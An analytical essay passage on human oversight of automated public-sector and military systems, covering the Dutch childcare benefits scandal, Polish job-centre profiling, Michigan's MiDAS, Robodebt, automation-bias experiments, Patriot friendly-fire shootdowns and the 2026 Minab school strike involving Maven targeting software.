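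Under these rules, a reviewer's findings were a poor test of the model. Suppose 30 of every 100 families have made a small mistake, and one of those 30 is committing fraud. A model that picked families at random would still lead reviewers to 30 apparent frauds in every 100 files, although 29 of those families would be innocent. The office would see a respectable success rate. If it then trained the model on those findings as examples of bad applications, the model would get better at selecting families like those it had wrongly accused. Amnesty warns that self-learning systems can amplify bias in this way, and the Dutch model had a self-learning component.

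The tax office also had a reason not to look too closely, because it had to show that its new methods recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the methods' cost. In terms of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, reviewers had the power to clear a family, but their employer gave them little of the knowledge they needed and an incentive to decide against the family.

In *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives concluded that the office had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The Associated Press quotes its finding that a fraud investigation could begin with "an administrative error without malicious intent". The cabinet resigned in January 2021. By that summer 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and the government had promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused. Some families had lost their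 homes. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) adds that the authorities removed hundreds of children from their parents as a result of the scandal.

### Nationality in the Dutch model

In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* that the tax office had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. The office had kept data it did not need on the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. It had also used nationality in its risk model and in searches for organised fraud, and the authority judged both uses discriminatory. When the authority first asked about this in 2017, the tax office replied that it did not select people for extra checks by nationality. Nearly two years later the head of the benefits division admitted that this reply had been wrong or incomplete.

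The government argued that asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen is not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty reasonably rejected this, since non-citizens scored higher because of their answer. The government also pointed out that the authority had not shown that civil servants ended anyone's benefits because of nationality. Amnesty replied that it had never claimed this. The discrimination came earlier, when the model selected files for review, so a civil servant who treated all of those files alike could not have undone it. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as others to face checks.

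Some reviewers also discriminated without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, staff investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Staff chose these families themselves, by database query or by hand, and knew why they had picked each one. If the model's output had included reasons, a fair reviewer might have objected to "not a Dutch citizen", but colleagues who were already searching by nationality would probably have thought it a good reason.

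Human review even reduced parents' legal protection. According to Amnesty, EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic only when the decision is fully automated. Families whom the system approved automatically had this right, but those under investigation did not, because a civil servant had handled their file.

The regulator has since warned that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used ill-considered algorithms, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

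### Polish clerks and the unemployed

Polish job centres began profiling unemployed people by computer in 2014. Clerks recorded eight facts, such as age, sex and disability, when a person registered, and collected another 15 in an interview they conducted from a screen. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, according to the digital rights monitor GISWatch. The total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. *Profiling von Arbeitslosen*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

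Clerks could change a profile they thought was wrong, and did so in 0.58% of cases. Researchers who studied the scheme with the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks had little time to consider each case, feared trouble with their supervisors, and believed the computer was objective.

Such a low rate would have been fine if 99.4% of the profiles had been right, but the tool was very unlikely to be that accurate. In *Are the algorithms misleading?* (2021), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska found that it failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers misapplied a statistical model meant for psychological testing and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. The clerks were therefore mistaken in believing that the tool was objective, but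 they lacked the data and time to find this out.

Clerks' fear of their supervisors would have mattered even if they had known all this. Accepting a profile was safer whatever the evidence, because a clerk who changed it had made a personal decision and might have to defend it, while a clerk who left a bad one alone had followed procedure. Albright's bail judges were in a similar position, since they could put part of the blame for a decision on the recommendation.

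The 0.58% may understate the clerks' influence, because they also asked the questions. The software accepted only fixed answers to interview questions that seemed open. A clerk had to choose which of 22 options best matched what the person had said about their main obstacle to returning to work, and a different choice could change the score. A sympathetic or hostile clerk could therefore affect the profile without overriding it, and the official count would not include that influence.

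Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded many unemployed people from support programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. The clerk's review was therefore the main protection for people who disagreed with their profile.

Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the profiling scheme, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute what data job centres could collect for it, instead of leaving this to a minister. In response, the government dropped profiling the next year. The ruling did not depend on whether the profiles were accurate or whether clerks properly reviewed them. Clerks had approved almost every profile for years without this causing alarm, and the successful challenge came from outside the job centres.

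### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes how it worked, based on court documents and interviews with lawyers. The system searched employers' and claimants' records for signs of fraud and sent a questionnaire to the claimant's mailbox on the benefits website, which many people no longer had a reason to check. Claimants had 10 days to answer before the system sent a letter accusing them of fraud, and 30 days to appeal. After that, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with penalties of up to 400% of the alleged overpayment. In most cases, nobody at the agency reviewed any of these steps.

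Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the findings the computer had made alone, and 93% were wrong, according to The Guardian.

The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but that also had "some level of staff involvement". *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these, upholding 7,582 and reversing 6,872, an error rate of 47.5%.

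The figures do not show that staff halved the errors, because both rates are shares of the fraud findings that the agency issued, and neither includes cases that staff cleared. If staff had received 100 flagged cases as bad as the fully automated ones, 93 of the people would have been innocent and 7 guilty. To reach an error rate of 47.5% while confirming all seven guilty cases, staff would have had to clear about 87 of the 93 innocent people, which would be excellent work. But if about half of the people in the cases they received were guilty, staff could have reached the same rate by confirming every flag.

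There is reason to think the two groups of cases differed, since nobody assigned them at random. A case may have reached a member of staff because the claimant had answered the questionnaire, for example, or because the records were complicated. The agency's phrase "some level of staff involvement" could cover anything from an investigation to a click. Whatever staff did, nearly half of the findings in the cases they were involved in were still wrong.

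The most common mistake, found in 72% of the reversals, was that the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. For example, someone might have earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Employers reported quarterly totals, so the records showed $6,500. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so the person appeared to be secretly working while claiming benefits. A caseworker could have spotted the error by asking the employer when the job ended, without understanding anything else about MiDAS.

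Managers also didn't need to understand the system to discover that it was failing. If they had properly investigated 20 random findings in the first month, they should have expected 18 or 19 to be wrong. They stopped issuing fully automated findings only in August 2015, and the results of the first review came out in December 2016, after federal officials had raised concerns. The agency has acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the period when the system ran without human backup, according to Government Technology. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the total at about 40,000 and notes that victims waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

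Michigan responded with a law that bars the agency from finding fraud unless a person has verified it. The law removes the worst part of the old procedure, but staff had already been involved in the cases that produced 6,872 of the false findings. Its value therefore depends on what staff must check before they sign.

### Robodebt and the limits of understanding

Australia made much the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. People on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with annual income data from the tax office. If the two did not match and the recipient supplied no other evidence, the department divided the year's income evenly across fortnights and demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment. A student who worked all summer and studied the rest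 of the year could receive a bill despite reporting every dollar correctly.

Robodebt's method was easy to understand. It used no neural network, and anyone who has had irregular work can see the problem with averaging income. In the preface to the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The method also broke the law, because the Social Security Act required officials to work out what a person had actually earned in each period.

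Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the Robodebt policy, warned in late 2014 that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the cases, told the head of her department that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe, but it continued. The Prime Minister of Australia's office, in its statement on the Commission's findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims at more than 500,000 and said that ministers had dismissed or ignored the concerns of victims, public servants and legal experts for almost five years. This was a Labor government describing its conservative predecessors, but the Commission's own report was about as critical. Commissioner Holmes found little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and "dishonesty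 and collusion" to keep its lack of a legal basis from being revealed.

Robodebt is the clearest evidence that officials can understand a system and still fail to oversee it. Taylor had what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and more of it than most because she saw the cases herself, but she lacked the power to stop anything. Senior officials and ministers had that power, and those who knew about the problem did not use it. A perfect explanation of every debt would only have repeated what the department's lawyers had already told them.

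Not everyone seems to have understood, however, because concealing the legal advice made sense only if some people who could have acted on it did not have it. Knowledge in a large department is uneven, and an official who keeps a warning from a minister makes the minister less able to oversee the scheme. The remedy is a duty to pass warnings on. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the Commission recommended that proposals for new policies include the underlying legal advice and state any legal risks. It also called for more review of automated decisions and stronger accountability, especially among senior executives.

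The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in November 2019. The government has accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* quotes the Commission's report: "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

### Whether officials simply defer to algorithms

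Automation bias is the tendency to follow whatever a computer recommends. There is good evidence of it in cockpits, but the evidence from public administration is more mixed, even though these histories, Poland's above all, could suggest that officials are prone to it. In 2023, the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments that tested for it in the Netherlands.

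In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, 605 participants made a decision about teachers. They saw a prediction of how well the teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people trusted machines too much, participants who thought the prediction came from an algorithm should have followed it more often. The researchers found no evidence that they did.

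The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated this test and got the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern is called selective adherence. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no sign of automation bias, and it found no selective adherence either.

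Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the third experiment shortly after the childcare scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, since the civil servants almost certainly knew about it. But they may always have differed from the other participants, or may have guessed what the experiment was about and answered carefully. The sample was the largest of the three, so the missing effect is unlikely to be due only to too few participants. The evidence for selective adherence here therefore comes from one of two tests, and the effect did not appear in the test with civil servants.

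The findings on automation bias are also narrower than they seem. Skitka compared students who had an aid with students who had none, and found that the aid made them miss things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared the same advice from a machine and from a person. Their experiments count against a special trust in machines, but leave open whether people rely too much on advice of any kind, because people who followed both sources too readily would show no difference between them. The participants also had no queue of claimants and no supervisor to fear. Polish clerks named these two pressures among their reasons for leaving profiles unchanged, and either could lead a clerk to do so without trusting computers.

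*'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, found a related pattern among Dutch police officers. They trusted and followed the AI's recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. The researchers see a benefit, since officers who do not follow the AI blindly can correct a faulty recommendation. The drawback is that an AI with fairer recommendations would not correct a biased officer, who would reject the ones that contradicted the bias. An officer's intuition may also be right, in which case agreement with it is a sensible reason to trust the advice.

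Selective adherence can introduce discrimination even when the algorithm has none. For example, a model might flag 100 families of Dutch descent and 100 of foreign descent, and be wrong about 50 in each group. Reviewers clear 40 of the 50 innocent families of Dutch descent. They find the accusations against families of foreign descent easier to believe, so they check less carefully and clear only 20. This leaves 30 innocent families of foreign descent still accused, compared with 10 of Dutch descent, and the difference comes entirely from the reviewers. Their oversight still looks good overall, because they corrected 60 of the model's 100 mistakes.

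A single reviewer would probably not notice this, because each decision to investigate further or stop seems reasonable on its own. An agency could find it by comparing override rates between groups and then rechecking a random sample of cases in which reviewers did not override the algorithm. This is one practical argument for adding institutional oversight, which Green proposes, to caseworkers' review of each case.

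The advice in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments was a simple prediction. Today's language models can also give reasons, and a leading question can produce reasons that suit the person asking, as it seems to have done in Seoul. Such reasons could well make selective adherence worse.

### The moral crumple zone

Officials may be blamed for a system they cannot correct. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish drew this idea from well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for the failure. This protects the technology but harms the operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

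Elish's description would fit one of these benefits systems if blame fell on frontline staff who had little control, while the system and the people who commissioned it escaped blame. Neither Australia nor Michigan put the main blame on caseworkers. Australia fits the description poorly because the Royal Commission criticised ministers and senior officials, and treated the staff who had to administer Robodebt partly as people the scheme had harmed. In Michigan, the state reassigned the agency's director, and news coverage blamed the computer.

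The Dutch case is closer but still does not match. The cabinet resigned, and the regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the fine was formally addressed to the finance minister. Yet the government's reply to Amnesty used the reviewers' role to defend the system, though it did not accuse them of anything. By stressing that nobody had shown civil servants ending benefits because of nationality, it treated the reviewers' decisions, rather than the model's selection of files, as the decisive step.

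There was no great public search for someone to blame in Poland, but the clerks did fear their supervisors, and the fear of blame can affect decisions even if no one is ever blamed. Elish's operators take the blame after something has gone wrong, while the Polish clerks seem to have avoided it in advance by leaving the profile as it was, since they might have had to answer for changing it.

The idea fits accidents better partly because an accident has a pilot or driver at the controls and a moment when they could have acted. A benefits scandal consists of thousands of small decisions over several years, with no obvious person for the press to blame. These four cases are also unusual because courts, parliaments or formal reviews examined them, and such inquiries tend to look at people higher in the hierarchy. When a single wrong decision comes to light in an ordinary office, the inquiry may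 look only at the caseworker who signed it.

In the Netherlands, Michigan and Australia, claimants were the first to take the blame. They had no control over the system and are not operators in Elish's sense, but blaming them had much the same effect on the system's reputation. The agencies recorded each false accusation as a detected debt or fraud, so mistakes made the system look more successful. MiDAS's 93% error rate became visible only when Michigan's agency checked whether the people it had accused had done anything wrong.

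## Military operators and automated targeting

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Both men aboard died. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar and classifies them by how they move. It then either recommends firing an interceptor or fires one itself unless the crew stops it. The computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar sets, so the display showed the crew a missile about to hit them.

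A caseworker who doubts a fraud flag can phone the employer, but the Patriot crew had about a minute and very little to check the display against, according to the board of inquiry whose findings Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004. Friendly aircraft answer an electronic challenge automatically, but the battery received no valid answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it was hard to ask anyone else what the object was. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have.

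The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They trained against generic threats and got little practice recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when the aircraft changed course.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system displayed the plane as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his plane, but nobody was hurt.

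The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. A system that recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in 5,000 for a missile would raise about eight false alarms, so a crew facing an alarm would have roughly an even chance of firing at a friendly aircraft. A crew that knew only that the system classified 99.98% of aircraft correctly would see no reason to hesitate.

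The Board concluded that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which suited the heavy missile attacks it was designed for, and that operators had learned to trust its software. The Board recommended giving them more involvement and control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, doubted that control would be enough without expertise. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that the Army had automated the system without working out what job this left for people, and that crews' trust in it was unwarranted. Their training consisted largely of drills that taught them to follow the system's recommendations without question, and Hawley thought a semi-automatic weapon was in practice fully automatic if its crew was poorly trained.

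### What Stanislav Petrov had

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker near Moscow where the Soviet Union monitored its early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

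Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, so accounts in which he alone prevented a nuclear war overstate his role. But he contradicted a system that his country had built to rely on, and his report informed a decision that Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to make.

The Patriot crews had less to go on than Petrov did. He knew that the United States had about a thousand land-based Minuteman missiles and was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five. He was also an engineer who knew the warning system well, including that the Soviet military had rushed it into service. Ground radars would pick up any real missiles some minutes later. They had shown nothing so far, though it was too early for that to prove much. If Petrov was wrong, the radar data might still reveal the mistake, whereas the Patriot crew believed that waiting would get them killed.

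Most of what an overseer needs is knowledge of the system's reliability and of the situation. Petrov did not know why the satellites had reported five launches that night. He knew enough to think a fault was more likely than an attack, though he later put the odds at about even. People remember him partly because he was right, and an officer who dismissed a real attack on the same grounds would be remembered differently. The case is therefore better evidence of what an overseer needs than of how often such judgements succeed.

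Habitually distrusting automated systems is no safer than habitually trusting them. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case in which the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

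### The strike on the school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. It was a Saturday morning, when the Iranian school week begins, and the Associated Press reported that the building was full of young children.

Reported death tolls from the school strike vary. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. By Bloomberg's count, no other American targeting error this century has killed more children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International's count of 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state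 media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers.

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. At least one American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

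The site then went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps commanders plan and coordinate operations. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the school was one of the targets recommended for the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

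Accounts differ on how much the AI contributed to the mistake. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and that it was probably a common kind of human error in wartime. The newspaper also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. This description of Claude's general role does not establish whether it had any part in choosing this site. By September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg were listing overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence, compressed planning and cuts to the staff who protect civilians.

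The two accounts can be reconciled. The database already listed the school as a military building, so the error did not originate with Maven. The later account adds that people stopped looking for such errors because they thought the software would find them.

### Who was supposed to notice

The officials in the Los Angeles Times report said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence about potential targets. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users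 often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

If the officials are right, these staff made the same kind of omission error as Skitka's students did when their aid failed to announce an event. They took the lack of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked. They needed to know that Maven was not checking the age of the data. Knowing how it ranked targets would not have helped.

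Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, argue that telling users such things is the job of integrators, a group that public debate mostly ignores. Integrators fit a system into an organisation, and have to make sure that developers know how people will use it and that users can interpret and question its output. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame either the design or the user. At Minab, Palantir could truthfully say that the contract did not require the check, even if a targeting officer had thought it was happening.

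CNN reported in July that senior US commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of CNN's reporting, adds that a flagged site needed a senior officer's approval before it could be added to the target list. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders went ahead for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school in Iran. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and quotes one source as saying, "It was obviously old info". Central Command declined to comment, citing the investigation.

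Bloomberg's sources describe people who relied on software to warn them, while CNN's describe people who overruled a warning. Both accounts can be true, because the commanders who approved the list may have seen warnings that the staff who worked with it in Maven did not. Automation bias alone does not explain both accounts, since commanders who dismiss an automated warning are not deferring to a machine. Trusting Maven and ignoring the warnings both made the list move faster.

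Another safeguard had largely gone by then. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams, which map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said that nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. A review might not have caught the error, but the team would have been looking for a school, which was nobody else's main task.

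After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter, who said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This probably makes the system safer, and it also makes the staff's old assumption partly true. Staff still need to know which errors the functions miss, or they will rely on the functions to catch those too.

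### What investigators have concluded

In March, Fox News reported, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a senior officer from outside Central Command. In July, members of Congress demanded the complete, unredacted investigation in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released it. Without the report, the public account of Maven's role depends on anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame from their own part of the military to a contractor, or the other way round.

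A United Nations fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to update the databases and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission held that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The warnings that CNN described would support that conclusion if commanders saw and overrode them, because the commanders would then have known of the risk. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

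The administration rejected the finding. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. President Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was responsible, said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

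Müller and colleagues point out that bad AI advice on starting a war is nearly impossible to prove wrong. Whether a building is a school, however, is a question with a definite answer, and a recent satellite image would have helped greatly in answering it. Target lists are therefore good candidates for human review, even when reviewers cannot follow how the software produced them, if they have time to check them.

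### Minutes per target

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If one officer had approved each in turn, that officer would have had about 86 seconds per target, not much longer than the Patriot crew had. The total had reached 5,500 by 11 March, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Over those twelve days, one officer would have had about three minutes per target.

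These figures do not measure how long the review of each target took. Planners drew up much of the list before the war, and many people worked on it at once. A better measure is the staff time available per target:

time per target = (reviewers × hours each) / number of targets.

Suppose a proper check for civilians takes two hours and a reviewer works ten hours a day. A team of ten can check 50 sites a day and finish 1,000 in 20 days, while one person would need 200 days. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, so even consulting it on every target would have achieved little by the end of February.

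Maven speeds up proposing targets much more than checking them. Staff used to spend hours preparing a target list, and Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes. According to Kahn and colleagues, before the war an Army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of those 2,000 people were not there to catch mistakes, but more people handled the material, and any of them might have noticed that a supposed naval base had a football pitch.

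When reviewers do not have time to check everything, warnings can show them where to look. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 50 errors and reviewers have time to recheck 100 targets. A random selection would find about five errors. If 100 targets carry a warning about old data, and those include 30 of the errors, checking them finds all 30. But if 800 targets carry the warning, and those include 48 of the errors, checking 100 of those finds only about six. Warnings that cover most of a list are nearly useless for setting priorities, and staff soon learn to click past them. Much of the Iranian data was old, so something like this may have happened at Central Command.

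Military analysts first updated the records for missile sites, aircraft and other mobile or threatening targets, and left fixed sites for later, according to Antena 3's account of CNN's reporting. This was a reasonable way to protect American forces but a poor way to protect civilians, since a building that was once a barracks may now be a school. Because buildings stay where they are, a strike on an unchecked one can usually wait. Officials wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which was a reason to strike missile launchers and perhaps some headquarters quickly, but a weaker reason to rush a strike on a site that nobody had properly checked in years.

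Human review can fail even when reviewers have enough time. Early reports about Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected combatants, claimed that officers had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect, and say that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If a commander sets that level at 90%, a reviewer with unlimited time who faithfully applies the rule will still approve strikes on the wrong person about one time in ten. Extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it to find new evidence or can refuse the strike.

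### Testing automation bias in cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias in military decisions. In 2022, they tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been extensively tested, others that testing was still under way.

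People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the best informed. But very few people were well informed, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the plane to work out the answer themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, their statistical model predicted that cadets would switch to it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2% of the time. The raw figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are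 lower because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right.

Training may explain some of the gap. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they expect to use such systems in combat. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and were more excited about it but also more worried about its dangers. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when they read that it had not, while the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

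But the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between the cadets and the public. West Point selects its students, and these cadets got 77% of practice trials right before the main task, compared with the public's 52%. People who can identify the plane themselves have less use for advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice trials are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were also mostly men, all attended one American academy, and took the survey three years after the public sample, which came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused the difference. A stronger test would randomly assign some cadets to the training and compare them with cadets who had not yet taken it.

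The cadets trusted the adviser more when they read that it had been tested. That was a sensible response, but it did not make them more accurate, because the adviser was wrong equally often whatever participants read about it. Officers in a real command also depend on what others tell them about a system, and if that information is wrong, well-trained officers will have good reasons for trusting the system too much. Hawley's Patriot crews, for example, did what their training had taught them.

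Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. They infer that whatever reduced automation bias did not reduce aversion to algorithms. That inference may be too strong, because they counted about as many trials as there were easier trials with AI advice in total. This suggests that the count includes people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

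Another limit, directly relevant to Minab, is that the experiment measured only commission errors. It could not measure omission errors because participants never had to notice a problem the system had failed to mention. They also had no superior demanding a thousand targets by morning. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior leaders, not with a bias in the operator. Training junior officers would do little to correct such procedures.

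### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and updated by the Biden administration in 2023, requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government says "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. The wording does not require a person to control a weapon by hand or approve every shot. Human judgement can consist of deciding when, where and why to use the weapon.

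Some flexibility is sensible. An officer on a ship under attack by a dozen missiles has no time to consider each interceptor, and a rule strict enough for a planned strike on a building would be unworkable there. But the directive sets no minimum standard that an investigator could use to judge a decision.

It also applies to weapons that select and engage targets, whereas Maven supplies information and recommendations to people who make the decision. As far as anyone has reported, people approved the strike on Minab and launched the missiles. A letter to Hegseth published by Senator Kaine's office (2026) describes the school as being on "lists of verified targets". If human judgement means that an authorised person signed off, the strike as reported involved human judgement.

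In a June 2026 memo, President Trump told the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. The Associated Press reports that the memo also requires an updated directive on autonomous weapons, and instructs the Pentagon to be deliberate in adopting AI and to choose systems that "respect the chain of command". Respect for the chain of command determines who may decide, but not how much that person must know. If CNN's sources are right, the senior officers who set the warnings aside were properly within the chain of command.

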